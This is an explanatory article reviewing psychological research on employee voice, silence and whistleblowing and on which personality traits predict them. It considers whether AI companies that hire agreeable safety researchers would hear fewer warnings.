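# Who speaks up about safety, and what follows from selecting for agreeable researchers

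## What counts as speaking up, and which traits are in question?

Speaking up at work means raising an idea or a concern, unasked, with someone who can act on it. Organisational psychologists call this "voice", and they call knowingly withholding a concern "silence". Whistleblowing is narrower than voice because it covers only an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing to someone able to act on it.

Who speaks up, and whether employers tend to hire or lose them, matters wherever a hidden fault can hurt someone. Companies that develop advanced AI employ safety researchers to find faults in a system before its release, but finding a fault does little good if the researcher tells no one. Many people believe that agreeable people tend to keep quiet. If so, a company that prefers to hire agreeable researchers is screening out those who would warn it about faults. Psychologists have tested parts of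 this belief, but almost entirely outside AI, on civil servants, military staff and volunteers in laboratory experiments.

### From a remark to a disclosure

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a flaw in a safety test a week before a launch. The scoring program has marked some dangerous answers as harmless, so the new model's pass may mean nothing. She might first mention it to the colleague at the next desk, which is not yet voice by the usual definition. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), a review of the field, reserves the term for informal, discretionary communication that goes upward and aims at an improvement, which leaves out talk among peers.

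Once she tells her manager, she is using voice, which can take two forms. If she suggests that a second program should check the scores in future, she is using promotive voice, which proposes an improvement. If she warns that the result is unreliable and that the launch should wait, she is using prohibitive voice, which points to a harm or a danger. Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison (2020), in *Toward an integration of research on employee voice*, note that organisational psychologists have mostly studied the promotive form. This matters for safety because a general finding about "voice" may rest largely on suggestions rather than warnings. They also note that scholars of industrial relations use the same word for unions and grievance procedures, and regard quitting, rather than silence, as the alternative to voice.

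Nothing so far counts as whistleblowing, because a bug is not wrongdoing. Under the most widely used definition, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. This excludes suggestions for improving something one merely dislikes. Later work by Miceli, Near and Dworkin, quoted in Ananian Welsh and colleagues (2021), repeats the point that an observer who reports an action she thinks stupid but not wrong is not a whistleblower. The researcher's case changes if her manager hears about the bug and tells her to leave the passing score in the safety report. The company would then be publishing a result it knows to be unsound. She can report that to the compliance office or the board,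 which is internal whistleblowing, or to a regulator or a newspaper, which is external.

Not everyone would accept the first of these as whistleblowing. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a restrictive definition, on which the disclosure must be freely chosen and must go to an outside party. Jubb saw whistleblowing as essentially a conflict of loyalties, and a person who reports only inside the organisation has not yet been disloyal to it. Near and Miceli had already considered this view and were unconvinced. They argued that telling anyone about wrongdoing shows that somebody knows and means to stop it, which may be threatening enough even when the report stays within the chain of command. They also thought it unwise to rule out internal reports before anyone had compared them with external ones. Later work, such as Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013), studies internal whistleblowing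 under that name. The broader usage is more practical, provided that one always says which kind is meant.

A second disagreement is over whether to count auditors and others whose job obliges them to report. Near and Miceli include them, while Jubb excludes them. Reporting a broken test is presumably part of a safety researcher's job, so her first message to her manager may be neither voice nor whistleblowing in the strict sense. Speaking up becomes discretionary when the manager says no and she has to decide whether to press on.

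### How often people report

Most people who see wrongdoing do not report it. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) cites a survey at a US military base, where 26% of the employees who had observed wrongdoing reported it. That survey, published in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (Near and colleagues, 2004), also found that employees who had seen safety problems were less likely to report them than employees who had seen mismanagement or sexual harassment were to report those. Employees who kept quiet mostly did so because they thought nothing could be done.

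The best-documented figure comes from Brown, Mazurski and Olsen (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, who drew on a survey of 7,663 public employees. The questionnaire listed 38 kinds of wrongdoing, including theft, bullying and covering up poor performance, and 5,473 employees had direct evidence of at least one kind in the previous two years. Of these employees, 39% (2,146) had formally reported the most serious wrongdoing they saw. Talking to co-workers or family did not count as reporting.

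The 39% includes people who reported because their job required it and people with a personal grievance. People who reported for any reason made up 28% of all respondents. That share falls to 20% without those who were only doing their job, and to 12% without those who had a grievance as well. But the survey covered only current staff, so it missed anyone who had reported something and then left. Rates in other surveys are roughly similar, at about 30% of observers in US federal agencies in the 1980s and around half in a later study of the Australian and New Zealand public sectors, reported by Government News. The differences between workplaces are larger. In some Australian agencies, fewer than 10% of those who saw serious wrongdoing did nothing about it, while in others more than half did nothing, which is hard to explain by personality alone.

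Nearly all of this reporting is internal. Among the Australian whistleblowers whose concerns involved the public interest, 97% went first to someone inside their agency, and fewer than 1% ever went to the media. Griffith University reported the same media figure from a later project. Fischer and colleagues quote the 39% as evidence of how often people blow the whistle, but the rate would be far lower under the definition they adopt from Jubb, which excludes internal reports.

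### Two meanings of "agreeable"

Psychologists describe lasting differences between people as traits, and the standard set is the Big Five: extraversion (being sociable and talkative), agreeableness (sympathetic and kind), conscientiousness (organised and precise), neuroticism (moody and easily upset) and openness (intellectual and unconventional). Researchers arrived at this set by studying which adjectives tend to describe the same people. Similar studies in more languages led to a rival set of six traits, called HEXACO after honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

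Three of the six HEXACO traits are close to their Big Five namesakes, but agreeableness is not. As Replication Index's *The Structure of Agreeableness* (2020) explains, the Big Five puts concern for others into a single agreeableness factor, while HEXACO has two factors, honesty-humility and a narrower agreeableness. This split is disputed, and several prominent psychologists have defended the Big Five. The narrower trait has a good deal to do with temper. Ashton and colleagues (2007) note that in several languages the words for patience and irritability belonged mainly to this factor. Lee and Ashton, who developed the HEXACO model, describe high scorers in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* as forgiving, lenient, willing to compromise and slow to anger, and low scorers as critical, stubborn and inclined to hold grudges. So a scrupulously honest person with a short temper might score in the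 middle on Big Five agreeableness, but high on honesty-humility and low on agreeableness in HEXACO. A study that finds "agreeable people speak up less" could be about either trait, depending on which questionnaire it used.

Everyday speech makes matters worse, because "agreeable" can stand for at least five different things.

Kindness is central to Big Five agreeableness, but it doesn't belong to any single HEXACO factor. According to *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, sympathy and soft-heartedness tend to "migrate" between three of the six factors, and the questionnaire measures them on a separate altruism scale. A kind researcher might speak up because she pictures the people a faulty model could hurt.

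Politeness concerns how a researcher speaks, and she can give a warning politely. Deference means giving way to people because of their rank. Neither model has a scale for deference, but Fischer and colleagues find it in right-wing authoritarianism, a separate trait that includes strict obedience to authorities.

Aversion to conflict comes closest to what people fear in an agreeable colleague. HEXACO measures it with a scale called flexibility, which is part of agreeableness. People who score high on this scale avoid arguments and go along with suggestions, even ones that may be unreasonable. At least one Big Five questionnaire, which Clearer Thinking's *Study Report* compares with HEXACO, also counts conflict avoidance as part of agreeableness.

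In HEXACO, modesty is part of honesty-humility and means claiming no special privileges. A modest person isn't necessarily quiet. Willingness to speak up in a group falls under extraversion, on the social boldness scale.

### Reading r and d

Studies of traits report their results mainly in two numbers. The correlation, r, measures how closely two things follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means there is no such relationship. Suppose 200 employees have all seen the same problem. Half of them are talkative and half reserved, and 100 of the 200 speak up. If r between talkativeness and speaking up is 0.20, 60 of the talkative employees and 40 of the reserved ones speak up. If r is 0.05, the numbers are about 52 and 48, a difference nobody would notice in daily life. Fischer and colleagues call correlations below 0.05 tiny, 0.10 to 0.20 small, 0.20 to 0.30 medium,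 and 0.30 or more large. Even with a "large" correlation in this field, many reserved people speak up and many talkative people do not.

The standardised difference, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals are spread. In the norms in Hochschule Bochum's *HEXACO results*, the median agreeableness score is 3.00, and the middle 80% of people score between 2.22 and 3.72. If the scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.59. A team that averaged 3.3 would then differ from the general population by a d of about 0.5 (0.3 divided by 0.59). Its average member would be more agreeable than roughly 69% of people. But if you picked one team member and one outsider at random, the outsider would be more agreeable over a third of the time.

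### Four phases of a decision

A trait could affect several points between seeing a problem and reporting it, and could make reporting more likely at one point and less likely at another. The idea of splitting the decision into steps goes back to 1985, when Dozier and Miceli adapted a model that Latané and Darley had devised to explain why bystanders do or do not help in an emergency. In their version, an employee has to take six steps: notice the wrongdoing, think it deserves action, feel responsible for correcting it, know of something that might work, settle on the best course, and judge that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A later study by Miceli and colleagues, summarised in The Psychologist, gave results consistent with a model of this kind.

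Fischer and colleagues reduce the six steps to four phases. They merge the first two because people usually judge whether something is wrong as soon as they see it. They also don't require the phases to come in order. For example, the researcher with the faulty test might feel responsible at first, fail to think of anyone who would listen, and then decide that it was never her business. For each phase, they use theory to predict which traits should make external whistleblowing more or less likely. Few studies have tested these predictions.

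| Phase | Steps in Dozier and Miceli's model | Traits that should help | Traits that should hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing and judging | Seeing the wrongdoing; thinking it deserves action | Big Five agreeableness, honesty-humility | None predicted |
| Taking responsibility | Feeling responsible for correcting it | Conscientiousness, Big Five agreeableness, honesty-humility | None predicted |
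| Choosing a response | Knowing of an action; settling on the best one | None predicted | Big Five agreeableness, honesty-humility |
| Weighing costs | Judging that benefits outweigh costs | Big Five agreeableness, honesty-humility | Neuroticism, emotionality |

In the first phase, the researcher has to see the false score as wrong, and people can disagree about whether the same practice is wrong. Even after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, 40% of Americans in one poll found it acceptable for their government to monitor citizens' communications. Fischer and colleagues expect people with more concern for others to be quicker to see a wrong. They make no prediction about HEXACO agreeableness for this or any other phase. One could argue that agreeableness makes people slower to see a wrong, since Lee and Ashton describe high scorers as reluctant to judge others harshly.

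People feel less responsible for speaking up when others have seen the same problem. If five people on the team know about the scoring error, each can assume that one of the other four will mention it, though a conscientious person should be less likely to assume this. The effect is well established in emergencies but less so in offices. In a 1991 study by Miceli and colleagues, whistleblowing was more common when there were more bystanders.

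Agreeableness should hinder whistleblowing only in the third phase. An agreeable researcher does not want to harm her colleagues or her employer, so she would probably prefer to raise the problem inside the company, at least while that seems as likely to work as going outside. Under Jubb's definition, this preference makes her less likely to be a whistleblower. It may not be a loss for a safety team, because the team most needs her to warn a manager before the launch.

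Finally, people who speak up risk being treated badly. In the Australian survey, 22% of public-interest whistleblowers said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly. A later study of 17,778 people in 46 organisations, described in a newsletter of IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the state of Victoria, found bad treatment in 41% of cases and negative repercussions of some kind in 81%. Someone who cares a great deal about others should be more willing to take this risk, and someone prone to fear and worry should be less willing. A researcher has less to lose if she can report anonymously and trusts that she will stay anonymous, and Fischer and colleagues expect these traits to matter less in that case.

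## Which traits predict raising concerns inside an organisation?

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the belief that agreeable people keep quiet. LePine and Van Dyne (2001), in *Voice and cooperative behavior as contrasting forms of contextual performance*, studied 276 American university students, measuring how well they did an assigned task, how much they cooperated, and how much they spoke up. The more agreeable students cooperated more and spoke up less.

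LePine and Van Dyne were interested in "contextual performance", the useful things people do at work beyond their assigned tasks. They already had reason to doubt that someone who does one of these things, such as helping her colleagues, will also do another, such as telling them when a plan is bad. Their earlier field study, *Helping and voice extra-role behaviors* (Van Dyne and LePine, 1998), followed 597 employees for six months and found that supervisors, co-workers and the employees themselves all distinguished helping from voice. Helping tends to keep relations smooth, while voice challenges the way a group does things and may annoy people. The laboratory result suggests that an employer who hires agreeable people for their cooperation could get less voice.

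*Extraversion, Neuroticism, and Employee Voice* (Li and Xu, 2020) reviews research in which more extraverted and more conscientious people spoke up more, and more neurotic people spoke up less. Cognitive ability was more closely related to how well the students did the task than to whether they spoke up, so an employer who hires for ability alone shouldn't count on getting people who object.

The experiment is a limited guide to workplaces, because students in a laboratory have no promotion to lose and may never see each other again. With 276 people, chance can also move a correlation by about 0.12 in either direction, enough to make a small correlation look tiny or medium. The finding has still been influential. Fifteen years later, *The Dispositional Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (Kakkar, Tangirala and colleagues, 2016) stated that agreeableness goes with less voice and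 cited only this study as support.

### Where agreeableness ranks

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give the larger ones more weight, are a better guide. Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, examined possible influences ranging from personality to the behaviour of managers. Li and Xu report that, among the Big Five traits in that study, extraversion had the closest link with voice and neuroticism the weakest. Zare and Flinchbaugh (2019), in *Voice, creativity, and big five personality traits*, pooled studies of voice with studies of creativity. They found that openness, extraversion and conscientiousness were good predictors of both, and did not list agreeableness among them.

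Chamberlin and colleagues would have ranked agreeableness first if it were more closely linked to voice than extraversion is, so its link is no stronger than extraversion's, which may itself be fairly weak. Li and Xu surveyed 435 employees of a Chinese state-owned bank, asked their supervisors to rate how often each one made recommendations and raised issues, and found a correlation of 0.14 between extraversion and voice. If half of a group of 200 employees were outgoing, half were reserved, and 100 spoke up, a correlation of that size would mean that 57 of the outgoing employees spoke up and 43 of the reserved ones. An equally strong negative link with agreeableness would mean that 43 agreeable employees spoke up for every 57 disagreeable ones. The link with extraversion may be stronger in other workplaces, but its weakness here is surprising because the questionnaire asked people how "bold",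 "talkative" and "shy" they were, and speaking up is a kind of talking.

Zare and Flinchbaugh also found that traits had similar links with voice and with creativity. This makes sense if most of the voice they studied consisted of new ideas, in which case these averages may not show who raises concerns. An open-minded person may have more ideas to offer without being any more willing to tell her manager that a launch should wait.

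Individual studies also disagree about traits other than agreeableness. Li and Xu summarise several, including a survey of professionals on management courses in Greece, a study that recorded how much business students spoke up in class (Crant, Kim and Wang, 2011), and one that asked about prohibitive voice at a Chinese information technology company (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2014). The table shows the findings Li and Xu report from individual studies, along with their own, for extraversion, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

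| Study | People | Voice measured | Went with more voice | Went with less voice | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LePine and Van Dyne | 276 US students | General | Extraversion, conscientiousness | Neuroticism | – |
| Greek survey | 334 professionals | To supervisors | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Extraversion |
| Crant and colleagues | 244 business students and undergraduates | In the classroom | Extraversion, conscientiousness | – | Neuroticism |
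| Liu and colleagues | 203 employees | Prohibitive | Extraversion, conscientiousness | Neuroticism | – |
| Li and Xu | 435 bank employees | General | Extraversion | – | Neuroticism |

Conscientiousness is the most consistent predictor of the three traits. It was associated with more voice in all four earlier studies, though Li and Xu didn't measure it. Fischer and colleagues expect conscientious people to feel more responsible for reporting wrongdoing, and the same sense of duty might explain why they speak up about everyday problems.

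### Why worriers are hard to predict

Neuroticism is the least consistent predictor, perhaps because, as Li and Xu suspected, it affects speaking up in two opposite ways. Employees who worry a lot tire themselves out, and exhausted people save their energy by keeping quiet. But people who have trouble controlling their emotions may also blurt out what they think.

To test this, Li and Xu measured personality first and emotional exhaustion three weeks later, all on seven-point scales. Each extra point of neuroticism went with 0.40 more points of exhaustion, and each extra point of exhaustion went with 0.09 fewer points of voice. Multiplied together, these give a loss of about 0.04 points of voice through exhaustion. Apart from that loss, each point of neuroticism went with 0.12 more points of voice, so the net gain was 0.08, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. For extraversion, both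 routes were associated with more voice, and the total was 0.34. Li and Xu only observed these employees, so the figures cannot prove that exhaustion causes silence. They do show how a trait can appear to have no effect when it has two opposing effects that nearly cancel out.

The same could be true of agreeableness. Big Five agreeableness includes concern for others, which is a reason to warn them, but on some questionnaires it also includes a dislike of conflict, which is a reason to stay silent. If a study gives each person a single agreeableness score, a weak correlation with speaking up might therefore hide the difference between agreeable employees who speak up because they care and those who stay silent to keep the peace.

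Extraversion also affects how much people's feelings about their job influence whether they speak up. Tedone and Bruk-Lee (2021), in *Speaking up at work*, surveyed 284 people working in the United States. Among those with low or moderate extraversion, people who were satisfied with their jobs spoke up more, and people who were thinking of leaving spoke up less. Very outgoing people spoke up about as much either way. If the same holds for safety researchers, whom Tedone and Bruk-Lee did not study, a company that makes its staff unhappy would lose the warnings of its less outgoing researchers first. Managers might not notice, because the most outgoing researchers would keep speaking up.

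### Initiative

The best predictors of voice lie outside the Big Five. Li and Xu quote Chamberlin and colleagues as finding that dispositions explain almost a fifth of the differences between employees in how much they speak up. That is a lot for this field, but the figure covers more than the Big Five traits. Chamberlin and colleagues also used relative weight analysis, which divides credit among overlapping predictors, and found that personal initiative got most of the credit among the dispositions. People with high initiative start things without being told to and keep going when they meet obstacles.

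Proactive personality is a lasting tendency to change one's surroundings instead of adapting to them. Psychologists have had some trouble distinguishing it from similar concepts. In *Employee proactivity in organizations*, Thomas, Whitman and Viswesvaran (2010) compared proactive personality, personal initiative, voice and "taking charge" (changing how work gets done) across 103 samples. *Construct Clean-Up in Proactivity Research* made the same comparison across 163 samples and 36,079 people, and aimed to reduce the number of overlapping concepts. It found that proactive personality and personal initiative were highly correlated.

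This overlap makes the result for initiative less impressive than it looks. Voice and initiative are both unasked by definition, so it is not very surprising that people who show one tend to show the other. An employer could still use the result, since past initiative is easier to observe than a future warning, but it doesn't explain why some people have the habit of acting unasked.

Xie, Chu and colleagues (2014), summarised in SBP Journal's *Featured Topic*, found that proactive people speak up more partly because they are more confident that they can do it well. The strength of the effect also depended on how much work employees felt their managers delegated to them. Managers can change both employees' confidence and how much they feel is delegated to them.

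Chamberlin and colleagues also found a leading predictor in each of four other groups. Felt responsibility, the sense that making things better is one's own job, was the leading predictor among attitudes to the job and the organisation. Engagement led among emotions and beliefs, the quality of the employee's relationship with her supervisor led among the things that managers do, and a positive climate led among features of the workplace. Some of these could be effects of speaking up as well as causes. A good relationship with a supervisor makes it easier to speak up, but a supervisor may also warm to an employee who brings useful ideas.

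### Suggestions and warnings

These findings matter for safety mainly if they also apply to warnings, or prohibitive voice. Chamberlin and colleagues found that seven influences, over a third of those they examined, had significantly different links with warnings than with suggestions. The seven were people's overall evaluation of themselves, felt responsibility, commitment to the organisation, detachment, psychological safety, ethical leadership and the openness of leaders. None of the Big Five is among them. This could mean that personality matters about equally for suggestions and warnings, or that too few studies had measured both to reveal a difference.

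Employees who made more suggestions also tended to perform better at their jobs, while those who gave more warnings tended to perform worse. This may be because managers resent bad news and mark down the people who bring it, because struggling employees run into more faults or prefer to blame the process, or because warning people takes time away from other work. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, but in each case a company that judges its researchers by their performance ratings would tend to undervalue those who warn it.

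Feeling safe seems to matter more for warnings than for suggestions. In *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) surveyed 239 employees in two waves and asked their supervisors how often each employee made suggestions and gave warnings. Feeling obliged to bring about improvements best predicted later suggestions. Psychological safety, the belief that one can take a risk in front of others without being punished for it, best predicted later warnings. Because the study measured these beliefs before the behaviour, it is somewhat better evidence about cause than a single survey would be. A safety researcher who has a strong sense of duty but doesn't feel safe might send her manager many ideas and still withhold a warning that could stop a launch.

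Kakkar and colleagues studied how two dispositions relate to speaking up. People with an approach orientation look for chances to succeed, and people with an avoidance orientation watch for threats and try not to fail. The researchers suspected that whether avoidance makes people keep quiet depends on what there is to say. The usual view was that it does so because speaking up is risky. They surveyed 291 employees of a Malaysian company that makes detergents and home cleaning products, and asked 35 supervisors to rate them.

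The results matched the predicted pattern. On seven-point scales, each extra point of approach orientation went with 0.34 more points of promotive voice (suggesting improvements) and 0.19 fewer points of prohibitive voice (warning about problems). Each extra point of avoidance orientation went with 0.28 more points of prohibitive voice and 0.19 fewer points of promotive voice. Anxious people may therefore be more likely to warn their colleagues about problems, even though one might expect them to stay quiet.

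This finding calls for caution because Kakkar and colleagues held one form of voice constant when they estimated the effect on the other. Employees who use one form tend to use the other too, so the figures describe what people prefer to talk about more than how much they say. The researchers note that some of the simple correlations may be weaker, and they call for replication. They also measured approach and avoidance through people's attitudes to looking competent. In a separate sample of 175 American workers, their avoidance scale correlated strongly (0.50) with a general measure of sensitivity to threats, but the two are not the same thing.

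The results also seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that neurotic employees gave fewer warnings. Neuroticism and avoidance are related, since both involve sensitivity to threats. Perhaps worry helps people notice dangers but leaves them with less energy or courage to mention them. If so, studies that control for general talkativeness would tend to pick up the first effect, and studies that don't would tend to pick up the second. There are many other possible explanations. *Differences in the Concepts, Antecedents, and Consequences of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (Li and Zhong, 2020) lists nine theories that bear on how the two forms differ.

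*Who Speaks Up?* (Wang, De Pater and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 171 employees of 10 service organisations to find which combinations of the Big Five traits, including agreeableness, reliably went with making suggestions or giving warnings. No single trait was enough to produce either, but some combinations were. This suggests that agreeableness alone doesn't determine whether someone speaks up, though it could still have a modest average effect. The combinations need confirming, because five traits, each high or low, can combine in 32 ways, which leaves an average of about five employees per combination.

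The evidence that agreeable people give fewer warnings is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they speak up less in general, and even that relies heavily on an experiment with students. Kakkar and colleagues used the standard questionnaire for prohibitive voice, which includes an item about advising colleagues against behaviour that would harm their performance. An employee could score well on this item by telling a co-worker to stop cutting corners, without ever having told a manager that the manager was wrong, which is harder and matters more before a launch.

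### Who does the rating

Most of these studies rely on someone's rating of how much an employee speaks up, and that rating may reflect the rater as much as the employee. In Li and Xu's bank, 44% of the variation in voice ratings was between supervisors, some of whom gave higher ratings overall than others. Extraversion, with its correlation of 0.14, accounted for about 2% (0.14 squared), so an employee's supervisor predicted her rating far better than her extraversion did. Some supervisors may simply have been generous, or people in some branches may really have spoken up more. In the Malaysian company, less than 3% of the variation was between supervisors, so the problem is not universal.

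Supervisors also know only about the concerns that reach them. They may not hear of a concern that an employee took to somebody else, and they may not recognise one that she expressed very gently. If an agreeable researcher says she is "a little unsure" about a test result and a blunt colleague says the result is worthless, both have raised the concern, but their manager may remember only the colleague doing so. Supervisors' ratings would then make agreeable people look quieter than they are. The error could also go the other way if managers like their agreeable employees and rate them highly on everything.

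Asking employees to rate themselves avoids these problems but creates another. People who think of themselves as outspoken will probably say both that they are extraverted and that they often speak up, which raises the correlation between the two. Zare and Flinchbaugh examined whether the links between traits and voice depended on who did the rating and on whether participants were students or employees. Both questions bear on the original finding about agreeableness, since LePine and Van Dyne's participants were all students.

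### When warning is part of the job

Kakkar and colleagues also asked whether dispositions matter less when a job calls for speaking up. Employees reported how far each form of voice was expected of them at work, and whether they would be rewarded for it or punished for not doing it. Two predictions were plausible. People might respond most to expectations that suit their temperament, in which case cautious people would give more warnings than others, especially in jobs that call for them. Or strong expectations might lead everyone to speak up, whatever their temperament.

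The second prediction was correct for both dispositions and both forms of voice. The effect of avoidance on warnings was 0.28 at the average level of expectation, and it fell by 0.07 for each point that the expectation of warnings rose. The effect of avoidance on suggestions was -0.19 at the average level, and one extra point of expectation would almost remove it. Since this was a single survey at one time, employees who didn't suit their jobs may have already left. But the pattern makes sense, because people who are about to take a social risk look for signs of how others will react.

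This study did not measure agreeableness, but it might work in a similar way. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences* (2022), a review of earlier meta-analyses, associates agreeableness with teamwork and with an orientation towards social norms. Someone who cares about norms should be more willing to object in a team where objecting is normal. An agreeable researcher could name the weakest point of each test in order to be cooperative if her safety team's manager expects every member to do so, but the same wish to cooperate would keep her quiet in a team that treats objections as disloyal. The evidence for this comes from banks, factories and classrooms, so the idea would be worth testing directly on AI safety teams.

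## Which traits predict whistleblowing?

Whistleblowing is harder to study than how often employees make suggestions, which a supervisor can rate. Few employees ever report wrongdoing, and those who do may not want to discuss it with a psychologist. Researchers therefore use four other methods. They describe a case of wrongdoing and ask people what they would do, ask people what they did about wrongdoing they saw at work, stage wrongdoing in a laboratory, or build it into a game that people play for money. *Personality and Whistleblowing* (Fischer, 2023), a dissertation that includes two new studies, compares these methods.

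Scenario studies are inexpensive, so researchers can recruit enough people to detect small effects of personality. But participants can easily guess what the study is about, and they lose nothing by saying they would report. Asking about past experience captures real decisions, though people may misremember them or make themselves look better, and each person faced a different situation. Staged wrongdoing shows what people do when they don't know what the experimenter is studying, but it requires deception, and testing people one at a time keeps samples small. Games can make reporting cost real money without deceiving anyone, but they can't reproduce the distress of falling out with colleagues. Fischer points out that nobody had tried all four methods on the same people, so it was unclear how much they measure the same thing.

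### One study of each kind

Fischer and Gollwitzer, in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, gave 724 people a HEXACO questionnaire online and showed them a scenario a week later. The delay made it harder to guess that the two were connected. Participants imagined being a doctor in a badly overcrowded hospital that was saving money and sending patients home very early. They said whether they would report this and, if so, whether to someone inside or outside the hospital.

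Fischer and Gollwitzer predicted that people high in honesty-humility would be more likely to report, and that agreeable people would be more likely to keep the report inside the hospital. The results confirmed neither prediction. Most participants (88%) said they would report, and agreeableness was almost unrelated to whether they would report or whom they would tell. However, an exploratory analysis linked higher honesty-humility to internal reporting. A participant with average traits had about a 64% chance of choosing an internal report, compared with about 74% for an otherwise average participant who scored one point higher on the five-point honesty-humility scale.

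They also tested the parts of agreeableness separately. Flexibility, the scale for aversion to conflict, predicted neither decision. However, the short questionnaire had only three questions on flexibility, and people's answers to them were barely consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.35, where psychologists usually want at least 0.7). A measure this unreliable could easily miss a real effect.

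For the recall study, Fischer and two colleagues surveyed members of a German online panel. Of the 596 who worked under a supervisor, 199 had seen an illegal, immoral or illegitimate practice under their employer's control, most often discrimination or a safety violation. About 49% of these witnesses (97 people) had reported it to someone who could act. Most of them reported internally, and only 12 went to anyone outside. Two-thirds of those who answered questions about the aftermath described some form of retaliation. One extra point of honesty-humility was associated with an increase in the chance of reporting from roughly 49% to 65%, and one extra point of conscientiousness with an increase to about 72%.

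*To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) describes a staged case of wrongdoing at a Dutch university. An experimenter told each of 149 undergraduates that a pilot study of sensory deprivation had caused panic and hallucinations, then asked the student to write a testimonial for fellow students that called the study "exciting" and "incredible" and left out the harm. Students could leave a complaint for the ethics committee in a mailbox in the laboratory, and 14 of them (about 9%) did. None of the six HEXACO traits reliably distinguished these students from those who wrote the testimonial and reported nothing.

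Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, had 222 students at a German university play a game in pairs. The students who were better at guessing the number of marbles in a jar became managers, and the rest became employees. For the first five rounds, each pair counted digits to earn 6 tokens a round for the manager and 4 for the employee. From the sixth round on, the manager also received 10 tokens a round to pass on to a real charity for South African children orphaned by HIV. If the manager kept this money, 4 of the 10 tokens went to the employee, who could either accept them or report the theft.

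Reporting sent the current and all later donations to the charity, but it also broke up the pair and cut the employee's pay from 4 tokens a round to 3. An employee who reported a theft in the sixth round gave up about 54 tokens, or almost €7, in an experiment where people earned €15.48 on average. Of the 111 managers, 88 kept the money at least once, and 33 of their 88 employees reported them. Ten of the 33 reported at once, while the other 23 took their share for a while first, so most of the whistleblowers had mixed motives.

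Employees who reported averaged 3.38 on honesty-humility, against 3.00 for those who stayed silent. This is a large difference, but some of it may come from the design. Honesty-humility includes not caring much about money, and reporting meant giving up money. The employees also filled in the questionnaire after the game, and those who had just taken a charity's money for several rounds may have found it harder to claim that they would never take a bribe.

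### The traits compared

Fischer converted the results of these four studies to the same scale, the standardised difference d. In the table, a positive number means that people who reported, or said they would, scored higher on the trait than those who did not. The last row gives a rough margin of error, calculated from the sizes of the two groups.

| | Game | Staged wrongdoing | Recall | Scenario |
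|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | – | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Openness | – | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Extraversion | – | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Emotionality | – | -0.51 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | – | 0.14 | -0.02 | 0.02 |
| People compared | 88 | 128 | 199 | 724 |
| Share who reported | 38% | 9% | 49% | 88% |
| Margin of error | ±0.44 | ±0.55 | ±0.28 | ±0.22 |

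The column for staged wrongdoing compares 128 people because it leaves out 21 students who refused the experimenter's request but didn't report it to anyone. Only 14 of the 128 were whistleblowers, so the margin of error is larger than any difference in the column. A trait could matter a good deal and still look irrelevant in that study, or look important when it isn't.

Conscientiousness is the most consistent predictor of whistleblowing, with standardized differences from 0.23 to 0.50. At 0.50, a randomly chosen whistleblower would be more conscientious than a randomly chosen silent witness about 64% of the time. A sense of responsibility may account for the link, as Fischer's theory predicts, but his studies did not test this explanation directly.

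The difference in honesty-humility ranges from almost nothing (0.03) to large (0.64). Fischer suggests that the trait matters most when people really lose something by reporting. Employees in the game lost money by reporting, while the Dutch students did not. People high in emotionality, who are more fearful, were more willing to report in the hospital scenario, where they only had to imagine the consequences, but tended to report less in the laboratory, where they might have had to face an angry experimenter. The hospital scenario also involved physical danger, which may worry fearful people more than, for example, false accounts would. Openness went with more reporting in all three studies that measured it, perhaps because reporting one's employer is unconventional.

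### Agreeable people see less wrongdoing

Fischer's dissertation predicted that agreeable people would blow the whistle less, because lenient people should judge a dubious practice less harshly and prefer a gentler response, such as mentioning their worry to a colleague. (The 2024 version by Fischer and colleagues leaves this prediction out.) But the differences for agreeableness range only from -0.02 to 0.14.

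The average difference in agreeableness across the three studies, giving more weight to the larger ones, is about 0.02, with a margin of error of 0.17. At the most negative value in that range, a randomly chosen whistleblower would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen silent witness 46% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The average is only a rough guide because it mixes what people say they would do with what they did. Still, these studies don't support the belief that agreeable people keep quiet about wrongdoing they have recognised.

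The prediction about leniency may still be right. In the recall study, agreeable people were less likely to say they had seen any wrongdoing. With the other traits held equal, one extra point of agreeableness cut the chance from about 33% to 19%. Employees filling in the questionnaire decided for themselves what was immoral, so a patient employee may have excused things that an irritable one remembered as wrong. Alternatively, easy-going people may end up in better-run workplaces, or seeing wrongdoing may make people less patient.

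This finding could explain why an earlier survey seemed to show that disagreeable people blow the whistle more. Bjørkelo, Einarsen and Matthiesen (2010), in *Predicting Proactive Behaviour at Work*, gave 503 Norwegian municipal employees a definition of whistleblowing and asked whether they had never done it, done it once or done it more than once. Employees low in Big Five agreeableness were more likely to report whistleblowing, at least when the analysis held their other traits constant. Fischer and colleagues estimate that the simple correlation was only -0.05. The survey did not separate employees who had stayed silent about wrongdoing from those who had never seen any.

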